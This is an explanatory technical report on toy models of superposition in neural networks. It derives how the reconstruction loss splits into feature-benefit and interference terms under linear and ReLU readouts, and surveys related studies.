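# Feature Benefit and Interference in the Loss of Toy Models of Superposition

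## What is the toy model, and what does its loss measure?

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network trained to compress a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then rebuild the long list. Each number in the long list stands for one property of an input, called a feature, and each number in the short list is one dimension. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built the model in *Toy Models of Superposition* to test whether a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They found that it can if most features are absent most of the time, and this is called superposition. The directions that represent some of the features then overlap, so a feature that is present interferes with the readings of others. Training reduces a single number, the loss, which includes both the error from features the network leaves out and the error from interference between features.

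### Where the question comes from

The model belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the numbers inside it. At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, whose length is the number of hidden dimensions. Each position in the list is a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one recognisable thing, which makes the network harder to explain. In the best-known case, one neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

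One explanation is that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues give two reasons to think this could work. First, a feature can be a direction in the hidden space, meaning a particular mix of values across the whole hidden vector, rather than a single neuron. A space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to one another (orthogonal directions), but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. Second, features of real data tend to be rare. For example, most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. If few features occur together, slightly overlapping directions will seldom interfere with each other.

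Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words), as well as abstract concepts, in a hidden space of at most a few thousand dimensions. They examined four families of open models and found strong superposition in them.

It is unclear how much of the original puzzle superposition explains. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that first illustrated the idea, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons in a language model add to its output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition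 in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the vector that a language model passes from layer to layer, but not in the neurons within the layers.

A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for or against superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of polysemantic neurons without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal and no information is lost. Superposition depends on the angles between feature directions. Researchers have to estimate those directions in a real network, but in the toy model they can read them directly from the columns of a matrix.

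### The data, the network and the loss

Nobody has a list of the true features of photographs or sentences, so Elhage and colleagues use synthetic ones. Each input is a vector x of n numbers, where x_i is the value of feature i. One can think of x as the activity of an imaginary larger network with one neuron per feature. The small network has to compress x into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct it.

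Each feature x_i is independently set to zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 20 features and S = 0.9, an input contains two active features on average, and about 12% of inputs contain none. At S = 0 every feature is active on every input, and the features are called dense. Elhage and colleagues say that the choice of a uniform distribution is arbitrary, and later users of the model have changed it. For example, Liu, Liu and Gore let active features range from 0 to 2 and make some features more frequent than others.

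The network first multiplies the input by a matrix W with m rows and n columns:

h = Wx = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … + x_n W_n

Column i of the matrix, W_i, is the direction in which the network writes feature i. The hidden vector h is the sum of the directions of all active features, each scaled by its feature's value. To read the features back, the network multiplies h by the transpose of the same matrix. Its reading of feature i is the dot product of W_i with h, which measures how far h points along W_i. Reusing the writing matrix in this way is called a tied readout, and it makes clear which direction belongs to which feature.

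Next the network adds a constant bias b_i for each feature. The simplest use of a bias is for features the network does not store. If h contains no information about feature i, the best possible output is the feature's average value, which is (1 − S)/2, or 0.05 at S = 0.9, and the bias can supply it.

Elhage and colleagues study two versions of the network, which differ in the last step only:

- linear model: x' = W^T h + b
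- ReLU output model: x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Since no feature is ever negative, a negative output is always wrong, and replacing it with zero always reduces the error.

The loss compares the output x' with the input x:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The outer sum runs over inputs and the inner one over features. Dividing the total by the number of inputs turns it into an average and does not change which W minimizes it. The weight I_i is the importance of feature i, which represents how much the feature would help in a real task. For example, a detector for floppy ears would help a lot in a network that tells dog breeds apart. In one of the paper's small experiments, with 20 features and 5 dimensions, importance falls by 30% from each feature to the next. An error on the first feature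 then adds nearly 900 times as much to the loss as the same error on the last.

Importance sets how heavily the loss weights an error on a feature, and sparsity affects how often such errors can arise. The loss also counts errors on absent features. If x_i is 0 and the output is 0.3, this adds 0.09 times I_i to the loss. Crosstalk usually increases the loss in this way.

The toy model is much simpler than a language model. It only stores and recovers its inputs, whereas a language model computes something new from what it has stored. Liu and colleagues list further differences: the toy model has no transformer layers, its inputs and outputs are in the same space, and it uses squared error where language models use a loss based on the probability of the next token. They still think it is a suitable stand-in for studying errors that come from representing features in too few dimensions, and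 this report uses it for that purpose.

### Reading the matrix W^T W

Writing and reading together multiply x by W^T W, a square table with a row and a column for every feature. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product W_i·W_j. For a single feature, before any ReLU, the output is

x'_i = ||W_i||² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i

The first part is the feature's own signal. The diagonal entry ||W_i||², the squared length of the feature's direction, is the fraction of the feature's value that the model returns. An entry of 1 returns all of it, 0.5 returns half, and 0 returns none. The second part is interference. Each off-diagonal entry W_i·W_j is how much of feature j leaks into the reading of feature i when j is active. It is zero if the two directions are orthogonal.

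With zero biases, perfect reconstruction of every possible input would require the table to have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. No choice of W can produce that table when n is larger than m, because the network compresses each input to m numbers before reconstructing it. The table can therefore keep at most m independent directions apart, but perfect reconstruction requires n. At least one entry, on or off the diagonal, must differ from its ideal value.

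The smallest case has two features and one dimension, so that W is just a pair of numbers. Take W = [1, 0], which stores the first feature and ignores the second, and W = [1, −1], which writes the two features in opposite directions along the same line:

```
W = [1, 0]            W = [1, -1]

W^T W =  1   0        W^T W =   1  -1
         0   0                 -1   1
```

In the left-hand table, the second feature has a zero on the diagonal, so the model does not reconstruct it, and there is no interference between the features. In the right-hand table, each feature contributes fully to its own output and also contributes to the other's with weight −1. Elhage and colleagues call this second arrangement antipodal.

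In the input x = (0, 0.6), the second feature is active and the first is absent. Under W = [1, 0], the hidden value is 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0. With zero biases, the output is (0, 0). With both importances equal to 1, the loss is 0.6² = 0.36, all of it from the missing second feature.

Under W = [1, −1] the hidden value is −0.6, and multiplying by the transpose gives (−0.6, 0.6). The second feature is right, but the first, which was absent, is reconstructed as −0.6. In the linear model the loss is again 0.36, and all of the error is now in the feature that the first code kept, not the one it dropped. The ReLU turns −0.6 into 0, so the output is (0, 0.6) and the loss is zero.

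The antipodal code does worse on other inputs. The table gives the output and the squared error for the same input and two others.

| Input | W = [1, 0], either readout | W = [1, −1], linear | W = [1, −1], ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.6) | (0, 0), error 0.36 | (−0.6, 0.6), error 0.36 | (0, 0.6), error 0 |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0), error 0 | (0.8, −0.8), error 0.64 | (0.8, 0), error 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0), error 0.36 | (0.2, −0.2), error 1.00 | (0.2, 0), error 0.72 |

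In the last row, both features are active and largely cancel, leaving a hidden value of only 0.2. The ReLU model gets both features wrong and does worse than the code that doesn't store the second one. If the two values were equal, the hidden value would be 0, the same as for an empty input. Shi and colleagues note that the ReLU decoder then outputs both features as absent.

The sign of the overlap also matters. With W = [1, 1], the features would lie in the same direction, and the input (0, 0.6) would come out as (0.6, 0.6). The false reading is now positive, so a ReLU doesn't remove it. For this reason, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive overlap as the harmful kind. A negative bias could reduce a small positive false reading, but it would also weaken true readings.

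### Three fates for a feature

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a feature once training is over, and each has its own look in W^T W.

- The model drops the feature. Its diagonal entry is near 0.
- The feature shares. Its diagonal entry is well above 0, and so is the size of at least one other entry in its row. This is superposition.
- The feature gets a dedicated dimension. Its diagonal entry is near 1 and the rest of its row is near 0.

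Toy Models of Superposition measures how much feature i shares its dimension with other features by scaling W_i to length 1, taking its dot product with every other feature direction, and adding up the squares. The sum is 0 if feature i has a dimension to itself. If the sum is 1 or more, the other features together can activate feature i's direction as strongly as feature i does. Each feature in the antipodal pair has a sum of 1.

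One experiment shows all three outcomes. Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU models of the same size to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, varying only the sparsity of the data. When the features were dense, the model gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three, much as a linear model would. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features as two antipodal pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

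A model can drop a feature that is just as important as the ones it stores. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of ReLU model on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. When the hidden space was small, the features still split into two groups, one with directions of appreciable length and one with directions close to zero. Nothing in the data distinguished the dropped features from the stored ones. The model dropped some because storing all of them would have caused too much interference.

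Guo and colleagues explain the split by comparing features the model leaves out with features it stores. A feature that is left out adds its own squared error to the loss whenever it appears, regardless of the size of the hidden space. A stored feature instead adds error through crosstalk, some of which falls on other features. The amount of crosstalk depends on the angles between feature directions and on which other features are active. Storing an extra feature therefore lowers the loss only when the crosstalk adds less error than leaving the feature out would.

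## How does the loss split when the readout is linear?

In the linear model, the average loss is exactly the sum of the error from features that are left out or stored too weakly, which Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit, and the error from crosstalk, which they call interference. They cite earlier work for the formula without deriving it, but the derivation is short and shows what the formula assumes.

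### Deriving the two terms

The bias comes first, because it takes the features' average values out of the problem. Let μ_i be the average value of feature i, and let z_i = x_i − μ_i be its deviation from that average. The mean squared error of an output is the variance of its error plus the square of its average error, and the bias affects only the average. The best bias makes the average error zero:

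b_i = μ_i − Σ_j (W_i·W_j) μ_j

The sum here includes j = i. The best bias is μ_i for a feature that the model drops and 0 for a feature with a dedicated dimension and a direction of length 1. Elhage and colleagues found both values in a trained model that stored 5 of 20 features.

With this bias, the error in output i is

x_i − x'_i = (1 − ||W_i||²) z_i − Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) z_j

The error is a weighted sum of the deviations of all n features. Apart from their signs, the weights are row i of W^T W with 1 subtracted from the diagonal entry. Squaring the sum produces squares such as z_j² and products such as z_j z_k. If the features are independent, every product of two different deviations averages to zero. If all features also have the same variance v, every square averages to v, and so

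E[(x_i − x'_i)²] = v [ (1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j)² ]

Weighting each output by its importance and adding them up gives the whole loss:

L = v [ Σ_i I_i (1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)² ]

The first sum is the feature benefit term, which comes from the diagonal of W^T W. The second is the interference term, from the off-diagonal entries. In each part of the second sum, feature i interferes with the readout of feature j, so the weight is the importance of j. Each pair of features appears twice, once with each feature as i.

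The feature benefit term is a penalty, despite its name. For a feature of importance 1, the penalty is 1 if the model drops the feature, 0.25 if it returns half of the feature's value, and 0 if it returns all of it. The benefit is the fall in this penalty as the feature's direction vector gets longer. If the vector's squared length goes above 1, the model returns more than the feature's value and the penalty rises again.

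Two features in one dimension show how the terms trade off. With both importances equal to 1, the code W = [1, 0], which drops the second feature, has a feature benefit term of 1 and no interference. The antipodal code W = [1, −1] has a feature benefit term of 0 and an interference term of 2, because each feature interferes with the other at full strength. In the linear model, the antipodal code therefore has twice the loss of the code that drops a feature, and the same loss as a model that stores nothing, which has a feature benefit term of 2.

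Sparsity does not change this comparison. A feature that is active with probability q, and uniform between 0 and 1 when active, has variance q/3 − q²/4. That is 0.083 for dense features, 0.031 at S = 0.9 and 0.0033 at S = 0.99. If all features are equally sparse, the variance scales both terms equally, so the same W minimizes the loss at every sparsity. Elhage and colleagues note that sparsity also makes no difference to trained linear models if they are optimized well enough.

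In a linear model, overlapping directions cause errors even when features rarely occur together, because a single active feature causes false readings of absent ones. Making features rarer makes these false readings and the errors from dropped features less frequent in the same proportion.

### Unequal variances and the general form

If some features vary more than others, each squared deviation averages to its own variance v_i, and the loss becomes

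L = Σ_i I_i v_i (1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j v_i (W_j·W_i)²

Each piece of crosstalk is now weighted by the importance of the disturbed feature times the variance of the disturbing one. Suppose two features are equally important, but one is active on 10% of inputs and the other on 1%. The first has about nine times the variance of the second. If their directions overlap, about 90% of the interference loss comes from the common feature producing false readings of the rare one.

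Shi and colleagues give a more general formula. It allows the readout to use its own directions V_i instead of reusing the W_i, so that the matrix M = V^T W takes the place of W^T W. For features with zero mean and equal importance, the expected loss is

L = tr((M − I) Σ (M − I)^T)

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. If Σ is v times the identity, the formula reduces to v times the sum of all squared entries of M − I, and a tied readout then gives the two terms derived above. If features are correlated, products of different deviations no longer average to zero, so the loss does not split into only those two terms.

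Covariances can make lossless compression possible. Suppose exactly one of three features is active on each input, always with the value 1. The three values then add up to 1, so any two determine the third. A linear model with two dimensions and a bias can reconstruct all three without error.

The covariance form also explains why a linear model gets no special advantage from sparse data. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the expected squared error of a linear readout depends on the feature distribution only through its second moments, the averages of x_i² and x_i x_j. After centring, sparse features and dense Gaussian features with the same covariance matrix give the same loss for every W.

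### Where the formula comes from

Elhage and colleagues adapted the formula from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), a study of how linear networks learn. Saxe and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, trained with squared error to map inputs to target outputs. They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

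Their analysis splits the relationship between inputs and targets into modes. A mode is a pattern in the input paired with the pattern in the output that goes with it, and its strength s_α measures how strongly the two are related. The vector a_α contains the weights from input pattern α to the hidden layer, and b_α contains the weights from the hidden layer to output pattern α. Training by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, then lowers an energy function:

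E = (1/2τ) [ Σ_α (s_α − a_α·b_α)² + Σ_{α≠β} (a_α·b_β)² ]

The constant τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Saxe and colleagues describe the first sum as cooperation, in which the two vectors of one mode lengthen and align each other until their dot product equals the mode's strength. The second sum is competition, which pushes the vectors of different modes apart until they are orthogonal.

Setting a_α and b_α both to W_i, and all strengths to 1, turns the two sums into the feature benefit and interference terms at equal importance. To get there, Elhage and colleagues replaced the two weight matrices with one matrix and its transpose, made the network reconstruct its own input, and added importances. For this formula they also left out the bias and kept Gaussian inputs instead of sparse ones. Neither simplification affects the result, since the best bias removes the means and only the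 covariances then matter.

Cooperation and competition are also visible in the gradient of the toy model's loss. At equal importance, gradient descent changes W_i in proportion to

(1 − ||W_i||²) W_i − Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) W_j

The first part lengthens W_i until its length is 1. The second part reduces the overlap between W_i and the other feature directions, whether that overlap is positive or negative.

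A network with m hidden units can keep at most m modes. Saxe and colleagues describe how learning can stop at any set of m modes, which gives 15,504 possible sets for 20 modes and 5 hidden units. Only the set of the m strongest modes is stable. All the others are saddle points, where some small change to the weights would reduce the error further, so there are no poor local minima in which training could get stuck permanently.

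This result determines which modes the model learns when their strengths differ. In the toy model with whitened inputs and equal importance, all strengths are 1, so no set of m features is stronger than any other.

### Sharing a dimension at equal importance

With two equally important features and one dimension, W is a pair of numbers [a, b]. Leaving out the factor v, the two terms are

(1 − a²)² + (1 − b²)² + 2a²b² = 1 + (1 − a² − b²)²

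The lowest possible value is 1, and every pair with a² + b² = 1 reaches it. The loss is the same whether the model gives the whole dimension to one feature or divides it between the two in any proportion. The signs of a and b don't matter either. The code [0.71, 0.71] has the same loss as [1, 0], even though it writes both features in the same direction, so that no readout of any kind can tell them apart.

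Three features in two dimensions behave the same way. The table gives both terms for several codes, with all importances equal to 1 and the factor v omitted.

| Code | Feature benefit term | Interference term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [0.8, 0.6] | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1 |
| [0.71, −0.71] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| [1, −1] | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Three features in a plane: two orthogonal, one dropped | 1 | 0 | 1 |
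| Three features in a plane: triangle, squared length 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Three features in a plane: triangle, length 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In both triangles, the three directions are 120 degrees apart. With the shorter directions, the readout returns only two thirds of each feature's value and subtracts one third of that value from each of the other two readings. Lengthening the directions to 1 restores each feature's full value, but it adds more loss from interference than it removes.

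The ties have a common cause. In every row of the table with a sum of 1, W^T W is a projection matrix, which means that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. In such a matrix, the squared entries of row i add up to the diagonal entry of that row. Write p_i for this diagonal entry, ||W_i||². The interference in output i is then p_i − p_i², and the total error in the output is

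(1 − p_i)² + (p_i − p_i²) = 1 − p_i

The p_i are squared lengths that add up to m across all features, and each is at most one. Each unit of squared length removes one unit of error, whichever features it goes to. If all features are equally important, moving squared length from one feature to another therefore doesn't change the loss.

Shi and colleagues reach the same limit in a different way. They consider two features that are either 0 or 1 and share one dimension as an antipodal pair. Even with the best scale and constant, a linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

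### Unequal importance breaks the tie

If importances differ, the loss of a projection code is the sum of I_i (1 − p_i), which is lowest when the budget goes to the most important features. With one dimension and two features of importance 1 and 0.7, storing only the first gives a loss of 0.7 and storing only the second gives a loss of 1. Sharing the dimension equally gives 0.85, halfway between the two.

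The Eckart–Young theorem implies that no linear model, even one whose code is not a projection, can have a loss below v times the sum of the n − m smallest importances. The code that gives each of the m most important features its own dimension reaches this bound. If feature m is strictly more important than feature m + 1, no other W^T W reaches it.

Elhage and colleagues observed this outcome in their experiment with 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions. The linear model always learned the five most important features. By the formula, omitting the other 15 gives a loss only 17% as large as that of a model that stores nothing.

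If variances differ too, features are ranked by importance times variance. In the earlier example, where one feature is active on 10% of inputs and the other on 1%, the rarer feature gets the dimension only if it is more than about nine times as important.

Sharing dimensions among features never lowers the loss in a linear model, so Elhage and colleagues are right, in that sense, that it is never worthwhile for such a model to represent more features than it has dimensions. Their footnote makes the stronger claim that superposition is never optimal in a linear model. This is too strong when features are equally important, because many overlapping codes then tie for the lowest loss.

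### Two lower bounds

When all features are equally important, the lowest achievable sum is n − m, even with separate reading directions. Shi and colleagues prove this from the rank of M = V^T W, the number of independent directions that survive the compression, which is at most m. The identity matrix has rank n, and the squared differences between its entries and those of the closest rank-m matrix add up to n − m. The sum is therefore at least 1 for three features in two dimensions and at least 15 for 20 features in five dimensions.

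If the readout is tied and every feature direction has length 1, the interference term has a higher lower bound of n(n − m)/m. The proof uses the eigenvalues of W^T W, the factors by which the matrix stretches certain directions. At most m of them are non-zero, and they add up to the trace, which is n because every diagonal entry is 1. The sum of their squares is therefore at least n²/m, which it reaches when m eigenvalues equal n/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of all squared entries of W^T W. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves the interference term, which is at least n(n − m)/m.

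Codes that reach the higher bound are called unit-norm tight frames, and they spread their directions evenly over the hidden space. Two examples in the plane are the unit triangle, with an interference of 1.5, and the regular pentagon, with an interference of 7.5. For five equally important features, the loss is only 5 if the model stores none of them, and 3 if it stores two in dedicated dimensions. The pentagon would therefore be worse than storing nothing if the readout were linear, although Elhage and colleagues found it in a trained ReLU model at 90% sparsity. The same is true of any code with directions of length 1 when there are more than twice as many features as dimensions.

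This results from requiring the readout to return every feature at full strength. Borobia and colleagues prove that the bound n(n − m)/m applies to any linear readout that returns each feature with a gain of 1, whether or not the readout is tied. A linear readout can avoid the bound only by returning less than the full value. For a tight frame, the best choice is to return the fraction m/n. In the pentagon, that means reducing the squared lengths to 0.4, which lowers the total loss from 7.5 to 3.

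Borobia and colleagues give an example of how shrinking can hide interference. They scale the unit triangle's three readings down by factors of 10, 20 and 20, which reduces the largest crosstalk entry to 0.05. Scaling each reading back up to full strength returns the largest entry to its original 0.5. A linear readout can make crosstalk arbitrarily small in absolute terms, but the ratio of crosstalk to signal has a lower limit.

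Reaching that limit is weak evidence that a code is useful. Borobia and colleagues found that codes with random directions come within 0.05% of it, given the best linear readout at full gain. They also constructed a code that reaches the limit exactly by giving several features the same direction. As with [0.71, 0.71], this code's squared error is as low as that of a code that keeps the features apart.

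### Squared error and the fourth power

The tie causes a practical problem for experiments that try to produce superposition, which Linda and Phil describe in a 2026 LessWrong post. Linda had trained networks with squared error to represent more small circuits than they had neurons, and added noise to the inputs. Linda expected each circuit to use fewer neurons to limit the noise, but still enough to keep the circuits distinguishable. Instead, each circuit ended up on almost as few neurons as possible. This is what one would expect if the loss doesn't favor superposition, because even a weak pressure against it would then decide the outcome.

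They then tested the idea in linear autoencoders with two hidden dimensions, separate weights for writing and reading, and no biases. Three of the four settings had three, four or five features, with exactly one active on each input, at the value 1. The fourth had five features, with two active on each input. They trained each network five times with each of four losses: squared error, the fourth power of the error, and two forms of cross-entropy, which is common in classification.

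With one active feature, squared error was the only loss that gave no clear pattern. The directions varied widely from run to run, and some nearly overlapped. The fourth-power loss kept the directions apart. Ordinary cross-entropy arguably produced superposition best, but it works only if one feature is active at a time. Binary cross-entropy, which treats each feature as a separate yes-or-no question, did worse. With four or five features, it produced two nearly orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. With two active features, none of the losses gave tidy results. Linda and Phil judged these small experiments from plots of the directions, and they regard their mathematical argument as stronger evidence.

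That argument compares particular codes. With one active feature per input, they show that the triangle in two dimensions and the tetrahedron in three have the same squared error per input as the orthogonal codes, 1/3 and 1/4 respectively. They suspect, but do not prove, that all codes have equal error in this setting if they use every dimension and have the best readout. This equality follows from the rank bound. The squared error summed over the n possible inputs is the sum of the squared entries of M − I, and Shi and colleagues note that the best readout reduces this sum to n − m for any W that uses all m dimensions.

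Random directions look slightly worse than the orthogonal code in this calculation because the readout for each feature uses that feature's own direction, with one scale for all features. For 20 features in five dimensions, the average loss per input is about 0.79 for random directions and 0.75 for the orthogonal code. The best readout for the same random directions would close the gap.

The fourth power breaks the tie because it favours many small errors over a few large ones, whereas squared error fixes the smallest possible total but not how the errors are distributed. Suppose again that one feature is active at a time, with the value 1. With two features and one dimension, dropping one feature leaves a single error of size 1 in M − I, and sharing the dimension equally leaves four errors of size 1/2. The squares add up to 1 in both cases, but the fourth powers add up to 1 in the first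 case and 4 × 1/16 = 0.25 in the second. For three features in two dimensions, the fourth powers add up to 1 if the model drops one feature and only 0.11 if it uses the short triangle, which has nine errors of size 1/3.

The same difference appears in larger networks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 hidden ReLU neurons and a linear readout to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, two of which were active on average. The network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest when trained with squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well with the fourth power of the error. The other exponents they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

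The spread is the standard deviation of the error across features divided by its mean. It was 0.999 for squared error, and a network with no error on half of its features and equal error on the rest would score 1. For the higher exponents it was between 0.028 and 0.046. In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The network also returned less than the full value of each active feature, which kept crosstalk on the inactive features small. The short triangle reduces crosstalk in the same way.

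Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got the half-and-half solution across ten random starts, so this experiment does not show a tie under squared error. Something in the network must favour dedicated neurons. The ReLUs in the hidden layer are the obvious candidate, because the exact tie holds for networks without them.

Borobia and colleagues compared squared-error and fourth-power losses in small networks of four widths. They scaled every reading up to full strength and measured the crosstalk that remained under the best linear readout. It was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum in networks trained with squared error, and within 0.02% of the minimum in those trained with the fourth power. One would expect ratios as high as 19 if a network had nearly dropped some features, because scaling up a very weak signal also amplifies the crosstalk. Random directions do about as well as the fourth-power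 networks, but the low ratio does show that the fourth-power loss left no feature close to zero.

Superposition can still occur under squared error. Linda and Phil point out that a random start can leave a network with overlapping directions that squared error creates no pressure to remove. Elhage and colleagues used squared error throughout and still found superposition, because their model had a ReLU on its output. That ReLU favours negative overlap, whereas the fourth-power loss penalizes positive and negative overlap equally.

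## How does the split change when a ReLU is added?

With a ReLU on the output, the average loss no longer splits exactly into a feature benefit term and an interference term. The split still holds for inputs with only one active feature, and on those inputs negative crosstalk adds nothing to the loss because the ReLU sets it to zero. The split fails when two features are active together, because each changes how accurately the model reconstructs the other.

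Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 and zero bias, and another feature adds crosstalk of −0.6 to its reading. In the linear model, the squared error is 0.6² = 0.36 whatever the feature's value. With a ReLU, the error depends on that value. If the feature is absent, the reading is −0.6 and the ReLU outputs 0, so there is no error. If its value is 0.3, the reading is −0.3 and the output is again 0, so the squared error is 0.09. If its value is 0.8, the output is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.36, as in the linear model.

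The off-diagonal entries of W^T W therefore no longer determine by themselves how much interference adds to the loss. Covariances don't determine the loss either, so sparse and dense features with the same covariance matrix can now give different losses.

### Sorting inputs by the number of active features

Elhage and colleagues recover part of the split by grouping inputs according to how many features are active. The probability that one particular set of k features is active, and that all the others are zero, is (1 − S)^k S^(n−k). The average loss is therefore

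L = Σ_k (1 − S)^k S^(n−k) L_k

where k runs from 0 to n. To get L_k, take every possible set of k active features, average the loss over the values that those features can have, and add up the results. With two features, the formula is

L = S² L_0 + S(1 − S) L_1 + (1 − S)² L_2

At S = 0.9 the three weights are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.01. L_1 covers two sets, one for each feature, so inputs with one active feature make up 18% of the data.

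L_0 is the loss on the empty input. The hidden vector is then zero and each output is just ReLU(b_i), so

L_0 = Σ_i I_i ReLU(b_i)²

This penalizes only positive biases, because the ReLU turns negative ones into the correct output of 0. As in the linear model, a positive bias can still lower the total loss for a feature that the model drops, despite the penalty.

### One active feature

If only feature i is active, with the value x_i, the hidden vector is x_i W_i. Output i contains the feature's own signal and no crosstalk, and every other output contains crosstalk and no signal. The loss therefore splits again:

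L_1 = Σ_i ∫₀¹ I_i (x_i − ReLU(||W_i||² x_i + b_i))² dx_i + Σ_{i≠j} ∫₀¹ I_j ReLU((W_j·W_i) x_i + b_j)² dx_i

The first sum is the feature benefit term. It compares the active feature's value x_i with its output, which depends on the squared length ||W_i||² and the bias b_i. The second sum is the interference term. Feature j is absent, so its output should be 0, and any positive output from the ReLU is an error, weighted by the feature's importance I_j. The integrals average over the values of the active feature.

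Elhage and colleagues also give the integrand at x_i = 1, where the resemblance to the linear loss is easier to see:

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(||W_i||² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)²

With zero biases, L_1 is exactly one third of this expression, because every error is proportional to x_i, and x_i² averages to 1/3. The first sum is then the same as in the linear model. The second differs only in the ReLU around W_j·W_i, which sets negative dot products to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

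For the antipodal pair W = [1, −1] with zero biases, both directions have length 1, so the model reconstructs an active feature as ReLU(x_i) = x_i, and the feature benefit term is 0. It reconstructs the absent feature as ReLU(−x_i) = 0, so the interference term is also 0, and L_1 = 0. Without the ReLU, the same weights and biases would give L_1 = 2/3, all of it from interference.

The unit triangle of three features in a plane also has L_1 = 0. The dot product of any two features is −1/2, so an active feature with the value 0.8 produces readings of 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, and the ReLU sets both false readings to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that recovery is exact at every value of the active feature.

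A plane can hold at most four features in this way, as two antipodal pairs at right angles. Among any five directions in a plane, at least two are 72 degrees or less apart, and directions less than 90 degrees apart have a positive dot product.

The interference term in L_1 consists entirely of errors on absent features. Roe and Goldstein (2025), in *alternative models of superposition*, left those errors out of the loss when they trained a model with no ReLU to store 100 features in two dimensions. Their loss counted only the error on one target feature per input. Other features could be active, but at no more than a tenth of the target's maximum value. When each feature was presented alone to one trained model, the highest output was at that feature's own position for 31 of the 100 features.

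Roe and Goldstein conclude that the ReLU in the original model mainly reduces how much interference adds to the loss. A commenter on their post objected that ignoring absent features makes the task unrealistically easy, since a useful code has to be readable with few false positives. The two views are compatible. A linear readout can pack many directions into a plane if false positives add nothing to the loss, and in the standard loss this is true only where the ReLU removes them.

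### What a negative bias buys

A negative bias extends this free treatment to positive crosstalk weaker than the bias, but it also lowers the feature's true reading.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out both sides of this exchange. They studied data with exactly one active feature per input, so that L_1 is the only part of the loss left, and solved its integrals. With equal importances, a positive dot product w and a negative bias b in the disturbed output cost

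(w + b)³ / (3w)

as long as b is above −w, and nothing once b reaches −w. An active feature with a direction of length 1 pays

(3b² + 2b³) / 3

Suppose w = 0.3. Without a bias, crosstalk adds 0.03 to the loss. A bias of −0.1 reduces that to 0.009 and adds 0.009 to the feature's own error, so the total falls. A bias of −0.3 removes the crosstalk but adds 0.072 to the feature's own error, more than twice the loss from crosstalk without a bias. That would be worthwhile only if several features leaked into the same output.

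The model can recover part of the lost signal by lengthening each feature's vector. For five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane, Chen and colleagues found that the best length is 1.170 and the best bias is −0.282. A feature value of 1 then comes out as 1.09, a value of 0.5 as 0.40, and any value below about 0.21 as 0. Some crosstalk between neighbouring features remains.

### Two active features

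Elhage and colleagues leave the terms for two or more active features to the reader. If features i and j are both active, their pair contributes

∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ [ I_i (x_i − ReLU(||W_i||² x_i + (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i))²
 + I_j (x_j − ReLU(||W_j||² x_j + (W_i·W_j) x_i + b_j))²
 + Σ_{l≠i,j} I_l ReLU((W_l·W_i) x_i + (W_l·W_j) x_j + b_l)² ] dx_i dx_j

and L_2 is the sum of this expression over all pairs. The first two lines are the errors on the active features. The third line is the error on the absent features, each of which now receives crosstalk from two sources.

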